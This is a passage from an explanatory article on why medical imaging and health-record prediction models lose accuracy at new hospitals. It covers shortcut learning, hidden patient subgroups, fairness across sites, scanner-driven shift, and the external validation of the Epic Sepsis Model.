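A hospital's case mix can also include patients outside the range a model was trained on. Lu and colleagues trained one version of a dengue model on Thai children and tested it on Indonesian patients aged 1 to 98. Its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. The model assumes that each extra year of age changes the log odds of dengue by the same amount, so it applied a trend found in children to people in their seventies. When the researchers tested child-trained models only on patients under 16, the AUROC improved. Models trained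 on both children and adults did not have this problem when tested on children, and their AUROC was always above 0.75.

The dengue model made worse predictions for patients unlike those in its training data, and training it on adults could help. More training would not help at the imaginary second clinic, because the model there is already correct. A hospital can tell these problems apart by checking calibration as well as the AUROC.

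### Patients hidden in the average

A system can perform well on average but badly for a particular group of patients. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A single label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different on a scan, so a test that records only the label can't show which kinds the system misses.

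A radiologist who reviewed a chest X-ray model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUROC was still 0.87. The model had apparently learned to recognise the drain, and it did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a quick diagnosis.

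Many patients who arrive at an emergency department with a pneumothorax won't have a drain yet. If one in five had a drain instead of four in five, the expected AUROC would be 0.2 × 0.94 + 0.8 × 0.77 = 0.80. This estimate is rough, because the same calculation for the test set's mix gives 0.91 rather than the published 0.87, so the published figures can't all come from the same comparison.

The hidden group can also be a rare form of the disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which made up 6% of the fractures in the test set. At a hospital where 30% of fractures were subtle, the model would miss about 4% of all fractures instead of about 2%. This estimate is based on only 38 subtle fractures.

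A good overall score can also hide weak performance on a common condition if the training labels are poor. On X-rays of bones and joints, another model had an AUROC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for worn joints, which accounted for 43% of the abnormalities. Only 60% of the worn joints were labeled abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, and doubt that this weakness would harm patients.

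Breaking results down by age, sex or diagnosis won't reveal a hidden group unless someone has recorded the feature that defines it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the information developers have about each image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that some failures depend on properties of the image signal that clinical records don't contain.

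Software can narrow the search by grouping images that the model represents similarly internally. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this with the pneumothorax cases, 84% of the images in a group with few errors had a chest drain, compared with 17% in a group with many errors. The method didn't usefully separate the bone and joint X-rays. Even when it works, a person has to look at the images and recognise what they have in common.

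### Whether fairness carries over to a new site

Developers can check a model for poor results in known groups, such as women or older patients, and adjust it until its error rates are similar across groups. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this fairness lasts when a model moves to a new hospital. They measured the gap between groups in how often the model missed a disease or called a sick patient healthy, the errors most likely to delay treatment.

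The team trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on images from Boston and tested them on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The models varied in diagnostic task, training method and the patient characteristic under study (age, sex, race, or sex and race together). Models that ranked patients well in Boston generally did so elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a much less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of task and characteristic, models with a smaller fairness gap in Boston tended to have a larger one elsewhere. The correlation was positive in the other 11, weakly in three and at least moderately in eight. For age and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), it was 0.98.

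The evidence on race is limited because only one of the outside datasets, the Californian one, recorded it. The results on race therefore come from a single move between two American hospitals.

One of the models went the other way, from California to Boston. Its task was to recognise X-rays with nothing wrong. In California it was about equally likely to call a sick woman or a sick man healthy, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston the gap was 3.2 points, to women's disadvantage. The error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women. In general:

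gap at the new site = gap at the old site + (change in one group's error rate − change in the other's)

Developers can close the first gap by adjusting the model where it was developed, but they have no direct control over the rest. The formula doesn't explain why performance fell more for women when the model moved to a new setting.

Yang and colleagues found a better way to choose a model. They measured how easily a second program could work out a patient's age, sex or race from the disease model's internal representation of the X-ray. Models chosen because they held little of this information had smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the original site. The paper reports a P value of about 10⁻⁹³ for one such comparison, but 42 test settings could not produce a value that small. It probably comes from comparing 1,000 computer-generated resamples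 of those settings, so it is little help in judging how reliable the advantage is.

The researchers also set a new alert threshold for each dataset. A hospital that keeps the manufacturer's threshold could see different gaps.

Different kinds of fairness can also conflict. Among models that recognise normal X-rays, those with more equal error rates between groups had less equal calibration. This is partly mathematical, because when a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect model generally can't have both equal error rates and accurate risk estimates for each group. A hospital has to decide which matters more to it before it can judge whether a model is still fair there.

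Later studies have looked at fairness in new places, but they don't repeat this test. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examines a chest X-ray model that uses both images and text. In five datasets from several countries, the model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps were larger than those of radiologists. This is evidence that the model is unfair at many sites, but not that moving it to new sites made it less fair.

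EchoNext-Mini's results in Boston look better, with an AUROC between 0.778 and 0.806 for every sex and racial or ethnic group. Otabor and colleagues rightly do not treat this as proof that using the model is fair, because two groups can have the same AUROC but different shares of missed cases at the threshold a hospital chooses.

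## Why do imaging models fail on new scanners and at new hospitals?

Imaging models fail at new hospitals for two main reasons, and both can affect the same model. Some models have learned to recognise a hospital, a scanner or a way of positioning patients, which predicts disease only where the models were developed. Others have learned what the disease looks like, but only in images from one kind of scanner.

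### How a model learns a shortcut

A shortcut is a signal that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. The chest drain that helped a model find collapsed lungs is one example.

During training, a model can reduce its errors by using any pattern in the images that correlates with the diagnosis, even if it has no medical meaning. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, and the staff who do this place a small metal letter in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Pneumonia is common among these patients. The letter is sharp and always has the same shape, so it is much easier to detect than a faint shadow in the lung. The model can quickly reduce its errors by associating the letter with pneumonia.

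Testing on held-out images from the same hospital won't reveal the problem, because the letter appears in them too and still correlates with pneumonia. The model would do about as well on that hospital's next thousand patients as it did on the test. But at a hospital that doesn't use the letter, the model loses that signal and misses patients it would otherwise have flagged. It raises false alarms if a hospital puts the same letter on routine X-rays of healthy outpatients.

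Sometimes a model can't get the best test score without using a shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so a model that ignored the ink would have done worse on the test. But it would have been more useful in a clinic, where the model is supposed to help before anyone has judged the lesion.

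### Models with the same score can fail differently

In other cases the training data favour neither the shortcut nor the real sign. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

A toy model shows how this happens. It gives each X-ray a score and flags scores above 0.5:

score = w × shadow + (1 − w) × letter

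Suppose a model scores each chest X-ray for pneumonia as w × shadow + (1 − w) × letter and flags any score above 0.5. Shadow is 1 if the lung has a shadow and 0 if it doesn't, letter is 1 if the metal letter is present and 0 if it isn't, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. If every pneumonia patient in the training and test data has both the shadow and the letter, and nobody else has either, then every sick patient scores 1 and every healthy patient scores 0. The model gets a perfect test result whatever the value of w. At a hospital that doesn't use the letter, sick patients score w, so a model with w at 0.9 finds all of them and a model with w at 0.2 finds none.

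The training data doesn't determine w here, so w can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that training starts from. D'Amour and colleagues tested this on a real program that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

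The copies' AUROCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera's test set was much smaller (287 cases compared with 3,712), which would produce some extra variation by chance, but a test that allowed for this still gave P = 0.007. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

A similar experiment with a program that classifies skin conditions was less convincing. The ten copies seemed to differ in accuracy on different skin types, but chance could easily explain the variation for three of the four types tested. The P value for the fourth was 0.03, which is weak evidence because it is the lowest of four. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

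If the retinopathy result is typical, a hospital can't assume that a retrained program will behave on its scanners the way the previous version did. The developer could use the same data and code, get the same test score, and still produce a model with different weaknesses.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In the classic study of shortcuts in chest X-rays, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

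A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 overstates how well the model detected pneumonia even at the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's, and both figures were about the same as for models trained at each place separately. The model scored higher on the combined images because it could also tell the two hospitals apart. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the others, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

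A second model, trained to identify the source of an X-ray, was right for 99.95% of the NIH's images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. The metal letters helped, but they weren't necessary. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were individually enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Traces of the equipment or the image processing apparently covered most of the picture.

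Zech and colleagues also tested whether a model that can recognise a hospital uses that information to predict pneumonia. They drew five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
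|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on images from the same two hospitals, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. Models trained on unbalanced data also appear to have done worse in Indiana than the model trained on balanced data. A real decline is plausible, but the difference could be due to chance, because only 39 of Indiana's images showed pneumonia and each figure in the table's last column has a margin of error of about 0.09.

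Shortcuts probably don't account for all the differences between the hospitals. All of Indiana's patients were outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's were too ill to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which must have raised the hospital's recorded pneumonia rate. Models trained at only one of the two large hospitals did significantly worse at the other, but not in Indiana, where there were too few cases to reveal a moderate drop in performance.

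Training a model at the hospital where it will be used doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a model could identify with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a model could use the machine as a clue to whether a patient had pneumonia. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they inspected the images manually.

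### Covid-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many teams trained models on X-rays of Covid patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another. Any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly, so it was almost unavoidable that models would learn these differences as shortcuts. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this kind to find out what the models had learned.

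Their first dataset combined 408 Covid images, taken from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, with 112,120 NIH images from before the pandemic. The models did very well on held-out images from this dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. (Presumably this means half of the AUROC's distance above 0.5.)

The team expected fewer shortcuts when it trained models on the Spanish images, because the Covid and non-Covid cases came from the same region. But these models also did much worse on outside data. The non-Covid images came from one hospital, while the Covid images came from several and were taken at a different time. Those differences may have been enough for the models to distinguish the two groups.

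To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues used software that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the model's answer. It sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. To check these results, the researchers swapped the markers between a Covid image and a non-Covid image. The predicted odds of Covid fell by a factor of about 280 in the first and rose by a factor of about a million in the second. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the Covid images, raised the predicted odds about 700-fold. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

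The edits show that a marker can outweigh everything else in an image, but a few examples aren't enough to measure how much of the models' average accuracy came from markers. DeGrave and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations for the loss of accuracy. Simpler models lost as much accuracy as complicated ones. Some of the Spanish Covid patients might have had no visible signs of the disease, but the loss remained when the team counted only the Covid patients whose X-rays a radiologist had marked as showing it.

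A model can even pass an external test by using shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at both the original hospitals and new ones. If sicker patients everywhere tend to be X-rayed from the front, because they can't stand with their chest against the detector, a model can use the beam's direction to predict illness at most hospitals without having learned anything about lungs. Such a model would be least useful for the patients doctors most need help with, such as someone with early pneumonia who walked into the clinic.

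The team concludes that only a minority of its models' performance came from real signs of Covid. This follows if shortcuts explain all of the observed loss in performance and some of the half that remained. Both seem likely, but the team didn't measure how much of the remaining half depended on shortcuts.

Better data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four Covid X-ray collections for two shortcuts, image sharpness and contrast. It found both in a collection that computer scientists had assembled and neither in three that medical professionals had curated. But one of those three was the source of DeGrave's Spanish Covid images, so a collection can pass these tests and still cause problems when combined with images from elsewhere.

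### What larger models and more varied data have changed

Training bigger models on images from more hospitals may not prevent these failures. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing the model's design made little difference in the Covid study, whereas better data had a very sizable effect. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that shortcuts aren't limited to Covid or to particular model designs, and that adding data doesn't necessarily help.

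Both can be right, depending on which data developers add. Adding data from a second hospital with the same disease rate makes it harder for a model to use the hospital as a clue. If the second hospital's disease rate is ten times higher, adding its data creates a shortcut. DeGrave and Janizek therefore recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. The pneumonia experiment supports matching the disease rates too, since only the balanced model's score at the original hospitals (0.739) was close to its score in Indiana (0.732).

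Training on data from more than one hospital may help even when the data are unbalanced. Zech's model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the models trained on one hospital. The margins of error overlap a good deal, but the extra data may have improved the model while also inflating its test score.

Some evidence on the effect of size comes from ordinary photographs. D'Amour and colleagues compared a standard model with a larger one that had first been trained on a far bigger collection of pictures. Two copies of the standard model disagreed on 25% of familiar photographs and 51% of photographs that other researchers had collected in a different way. Two copies of the larger model disagreed on 9% and 25%. Scale cut the disagreement by at least half, but copies of the larger model still disagreed more than twice as often on unfamiliar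 photographs as on familiar ones.

These photographs differ greatly from X-rays, and much larger models have appeared since 2020. But the reviews by Yu, Suleman and their colleagues contain no evidence that larger training sets or newer models have eliminated the drop in performance at new sites. Larger and more varied training sets have probably made models more reliable on average, but it is probably still unsafe for a hospital to skip testing a model on its own scanners.

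### How a scanner changes the picture

Even a model without shortcuts can fail when a change of equipment causes acquisition shift. Equipment can alter an image at several points between the patient and the model:

- **Detector.** It turns radiation, light or sound into numbers, and detectors differ in sharpness, sensitivity and noise.
- **Settings.** Staff choose the dose and other settings. A lower X-ray dose makes a grainier image, which is how Halamka and Cerrato explain the stroke detector's failure at the Mayo Clinic. Working conditions matter here too, since a good camera can still take a poor photograph in a badly lit room.
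- **Reconstruction.** CT and MRI scanners don't record a picture directly. Software calculates it from raw measurements and can make it smoother or sharper.
- **Processing.** More software adjusts the contrast, sharpens edges and removes noise.
- **Storage.** The hospital's archive may compress the image or, as at Mount Sinai's emergency department, reverse black and white.

*Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes how mammograms (breast X-rays) are processed. The machine first corrects for faulty detector elements and uneven sensitivity. The resulting image has far more levels of brightness than a person can distinguish, so the manufacturer's software compresses the range and enhances the structures a radiologist needs to see. Each manufacturer keeps its method secret, hospitals use different versions of it, and some suppliers adjust it to suit local radiologists'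 tastes. Two hospitals with identical machines could therefore give a model quite different images.

A slightly sharper image usually gives a radiologist little trouble, but it can mislead a model. Suppose a model has learned that cancers often have fine spikes at their edges. If new software sharpens every edge, harmless lumps may also appear spiky, and the model may classify them as cancer.

A common remedy for dataset shift is to retrain the model with more weight on the training patients who most resemble those at the new hospital. Butler and colleagues use an imaginary sepsis model to explain why this can fail when equipment is the cause. The two hospitals in their example have different monitors, so the same patient would produce different readings at each. Reweighting changes which patients count most, but their readings still come from the old monitor, so the hospital has to correct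 the measurements instead.

### Two retinal scanners in one hospital

The clearest measurement of how a scanner alone can affect a model's performance comes from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional retinal scans and recommends one of four actions, from urgent referral to observation only.

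The system uses two networks in sequence. The first segments the scan, which means it labels each point as one of 15 classes, such as a layer of the retina, fluid or an imaging fault. The second recommends a referral using only the resulting map. The team trained the first network on 877 scans that people had partly outlined by hand and the second on 14,884 scans with known diagnoses.

The system made the wrong recommendation for 5.5% of 997 new patients scanned with the original type of machine, about the same error rate as the two best specialists who looked at the same scans. It was wrong for 46.6% of 116 patients scanned with another manufacturer's machine, because the first network mislabeled unfamiliar textures as extra layers of the retina.

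The team had people outline parts of 152 scans from the new machine, then retrained the first network with these scans added to its training data, leaving the second network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or four of 116 patients.

| Scanner | Patients or scans tested | Wrong referrals before adaptation | Wrong referrals after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Topcon) | 997 | 5.5% | not needed |
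| Second (Heidelberg Spectralis) | 116 | 46.6% | 3.4% |
| Third (Zeiss Cirrus) | 61 | 16.4% | 9.8% |

Since the second network hadn't changed, it must already have been able to identify disease well enough, and nearly all of the extra errors came from how the new machine imaged the retina. With so few patients, the true error rate after adaptation could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so there is no reason to think the system became better on the new machine than on the old one. The result for the third machine is even less certain. The team retrained the network with only six more scans, and the improvement was only four fewer errors.

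The failure was also easy to see because De Fauw and colleagues had trained five copies of the segmentation network, and the copies produced strongly different maps of the same scan from the second machine. After retraining, the copies agreed about most structures. D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect with their new camera. Here the disagreement could serve as a warning, because it appears before anyone knows the patient's diagnosis.

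A hospital can't repair every system this way. Moorfields could ask experts to outline the retina because doctors already knew which tissues mattered. De Fauw and colleagues note that a map of tissues may leave out information that other diagnoses require.

### Breast screening after a change of equipment

The retinal system failed so badly that any doctor would have noticed. A new scanner can also change a model's scores without changing how it ranks patients, which is harder to notice.

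In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) tested a model that looks for cancer in mammograms. They set its alert threshold on images from one manufacturer's scanner, at the point where sensitivity and specificity were equal, and then tested it on three other manufacturers' scanners. The AUROC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted. A service that kept the original threshold would have missed more cancers or recalled more healthy women than planned, depending on whether the scores fell or rose.

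Their correction needs no diagnoses. It replaces each score from the new scanner with the score that holds the same rank on the original one:

corrected score = the original-scanner score with the same share of images below it

Suppose a system flags images that score above a threshold of 0.6, and 10% of images from the original scanner do. On the new scanner all scores are higher, and 30% are above 0.6. A score of 0.8 on the new scanner is higher than 90% of that scanner's scores, so the correction changes it to 0.6, which is higher than 90% of the original scanner's scores. After the correction, the system flags 10% of images again.

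The correction largely restored the intended balance on all three scanners. On one of them, it also raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. The index barely changed on the other two (from 0.599 to 0.594 and from 0.644 to 0.640), so there the correction exchanged one kind of error for the other. The scanner with the large improvement was the only one of the four in Hungary rather than Britain, so differences between the women in the two countries may have contributed to the shift.

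About 250 women's images from the new scanner were enough, which a busy screening service would collect quickly. The method has limits, though:

- It keeps the order of the scores from each scanner, so it can't help when a model has stopped ranking that scanner's patients correctly.
- It assumes that the new scanner's patients are about as likely to be ill as the old one's. This is fairly safe in breast screening, where about 2% of the images in the study showed cancer and even a doubling would hardly change the overall spread of scores. It would be disastrous between Zech's hospitals. If a system flagged 5% of the NIH's X-rays, the correction would make it flag 5% of Mount Sinai's, where 34% showed pneumonia, and it would miss at least 85% of the cases.
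- Roschewitz and colleagues only simulated a software update, by making the images sharper. A real update could change them in more complicated ways.

*The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* examines a real update to the software for an ultrasound technique that measures how stiff a breast lump is. Some models generalised well to the updated software and others did poorly. A hospital therefore can't tell from the update alone whether its model will be affected.

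A model's scores can also shift in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a system used at two screening services, with thresholds based on earlier data. After about two weeks, the system was recommending that 11.3% of women at the first service and 12.3% at the second come back for more tests, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team changed the thresholds, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUROC was 0.98 both in the earlier data and in live use.

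New equipment is only one possible cause of such a rise. The mix of women attending varied a lot from week to week, which made it hard to tell a lasting shift from chance variation.

### Dividing the loss between scanners and experts

When a model does worse at a new hospital, both the scanner and the experts who supply the correct answers have often changed. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of these two changes on a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. They scored the model mainly with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when its outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap.

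The effects are hard to separate because they can interact. Suppose the Dice score falls by 4 points if only the scanner changes, by 6 if only the expert changes, and by 14 if both do. The scanner costs 4 points if it changes first but 8 if it changes second. Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result fairly, take the average over every possible order:

scanner's share = ½ × [4 + (14 − 6)] = 6 points

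expert's share = ½ × [6 + (14 − 4)] = 8 points

The shares add up to the full 14 points. To use this method, the team needed to know how the model would perform if only one of the two had changed, but had no direct sample of such cases. It estimated that performance by training other networks to tell the old setting from the new one, then giving more weight to training cases that resembled those from the new setting.

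The data covered 53 patients from four centres, with outlines by seven experts. In one experiment, the team trained the model on one expert's outlines and tested it against another's. In the other, they trained it on data from three centres and tested it on data from the fourth.

| What the team changed | Dice loss due to images | Dice loss due to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.6% ± 7.1% | 7.4% ± 8.9% |
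| Centre | 6.5% ± 9.1% | 2.6% ± 5.8% |

In both experiments, the method assigned most of the loss to whatever the team had deliberately changed, as it should. But every spread in the table is larger than the average next to it, so a hospital can't use these figures to predict how much it would lose. The method also attributed a small loss to the images when only the expert was supposed to change. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that the experts may have outlined different sets of cases or changed their habits over time, and they call for tests on artificial data where the right answer is known.

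The weighting step is also weaker when the new scanner is very different from those used for the training data, because it can only give more weight to images already in that data. If none of those images resemble the new machine's, as seems to have happened with the second retinal scanner, the estimate is based on little relevant data.

Unlike the loss due to the scanner, the loss due to the experts partly reflects disagreement about where a lesion ends. If two experts draw the edge of a lesion differently, a model trained on one expert's outlines will score lower against the other's, even on the same scan of the same patient. A new scanner or better correction of its images would not reduce that part of the loss.

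## How do a hospital's records and definitions mislead a model?

Most entries in a patient's record exist because staff decided to order a test, start a treatment or write down a diagnosis. A risk score trained on records therefore reflects those decisions as well as the patients' illnesses. It can lose accuracy at a hospital where doctors order tests for different reasons, or treat or define the same illness differently, even if the patients are the same.

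### What a test order reveals

A doctor who orders a blood test usually has a reason, so the order is a clue to the patient's condition before any result comes back. The absence of a test is also a clue, and statisticians call this informative missingness.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured the effect in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether the test had been ordered was associated with three-year survival, regardless of its result. In 118 of the 174 tests for which the team could compare timing with results, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. This makes sense because doctors seldom order blood tests at three in the morning for patients who are doing well.

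Sicker patients also have more data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Severely ill patients (class 4 on the anaesthetists' scale of physical health) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1). Developers who keep only patients with plenty of results will therefore train their model on unusually sick people.

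A model can use these clues well while doctors' habits stay the same. Suppose doctors at one hospital measure lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood during severe illness, only when they suspect sepsis. They order it for 80% of patients with sepsis and 5% of the others, so an order multiplies the odds of sepsis by 16. If 5% of all patients have sepsis, a patient with an order has a 46% risk. At another hospital, nurses order lactate on arrival for anyone with a fever, which covers 95% of the patients with sepsis and half of the others. An order there multiplies the odds by only 1.9, so the patient's risk is 9%, but a model trained at the first hospital would still put it at 46%. This concept shift comes from the hospitals' different rules for ordering the test, not from the patients or the laboratory.

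### When good care hides a risk

Treatment can make a dangerous condition look harmless. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that learned from pneumonia records that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which more than made up for the added danger.

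The program's predictions were accurate for patients who got that care, but using them to decide who could go home, as the project intended, would have been dangerous. Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care and 5% die in intensive care, while 10% of other pneumonia patients die on an ordinary ward. The records show 5% and 10%, so a model ranks the asthma patients as safer. If doctors then treat them as low-risk, their death rate rises towards 20%. Testing the model on held-out records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in those records went to intensive care too.

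### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

The Epic Sepsis Model is perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in healthcare, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). It comes with Epic's patient-record software and regularly recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis as staff enter new data. Version 1 adds up weighted entries from the record, using the same weights at every hospital.

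*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues set the alert threshold at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. They found that at this threshold the system raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). It caught the other 843, so about one in eight hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis.

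Doctors were already giving antibiotics to many of the 843 patients. The system flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. They made up 7% of all patients with sepsis, although this figure is easily misread as 7% of those whom doctors had missed. There was about one such patient for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arises because the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had counted every case that a hospital billed as sepsis. Billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned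 to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which limits its usefulness for patients they overlook.

The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and discarded scores that came after a clinician intervened. Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differ over what sepsis is and when it begins. A study that Dutta and colleagues cite supports his point that the definition matters. It identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, the top of Epic's range. But it used different patients, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

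Epic disputed the Michigan results. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the threshold was low, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Doctors and nurses on the wards, it said, would need a higher one. It also argued that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic adds that customers can see the model's full formula.

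The point about the 183 patients is fair, and whether finding them justifies nearly 7,000 alerts is a matter of judgement. The argument about the threshold is weaker. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the system would have missed at least as many cases of sepsis, and probably more. The threshold also has no effect on the AUROC.

### Scores that come after the doctor's suspicion

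Suppose a model gives a patient a sepsis risk score of 4 at noon. At 2 p.m. a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and the score jumps to 12. The patient meets the formal sepsis criteria at 5 p.m. If researchers count every score before 5 p.m., the model gets credit for an early warning, although the doctor acted first.

This could easily happen with version 1, which used antibiotics as a predictor, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

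Researchers at Michigan measured the effect in a study of about 77,000 adults, published in 2024 under the lead authorship of Fahad Kamran. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports how the AUROC depended on which scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores during the hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
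| Only those before a blood culture order | 0.53 |

Dutta and colleagues quote an even lower figure from the same study, 0.47, for scores from before treatment began. Both 0.47 and 0.53 are close to what guessing would produce. Cisco Research, the National Science Foundation and a research programme at the university funded the work.

The model, the hospital and the patients were the same throughout, so timing alone could change the AUROC by 0.25 or more. When every score was counted, the model did better in Michigan than Epic had reported. Epic may not have counted such late scores, so the model may still have lost some accuracy in the move to Michigan. But the move is a less convincing explanation for the poor result than it first appears.

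An early cut-off can also make a model look worse than it is. If researchers use each patient's highest score, a patient whose doctor orders a culture after two hours has only a few early scores, while a patient who never gets sepsis has scores from the whole stay. This could push the AUROC below 0.5 even if the model had some skill. Still, an alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis, and there is little evidence that version 1 could rank patients at that stage.

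### Nine hospitals and the 2026 meta-analysis

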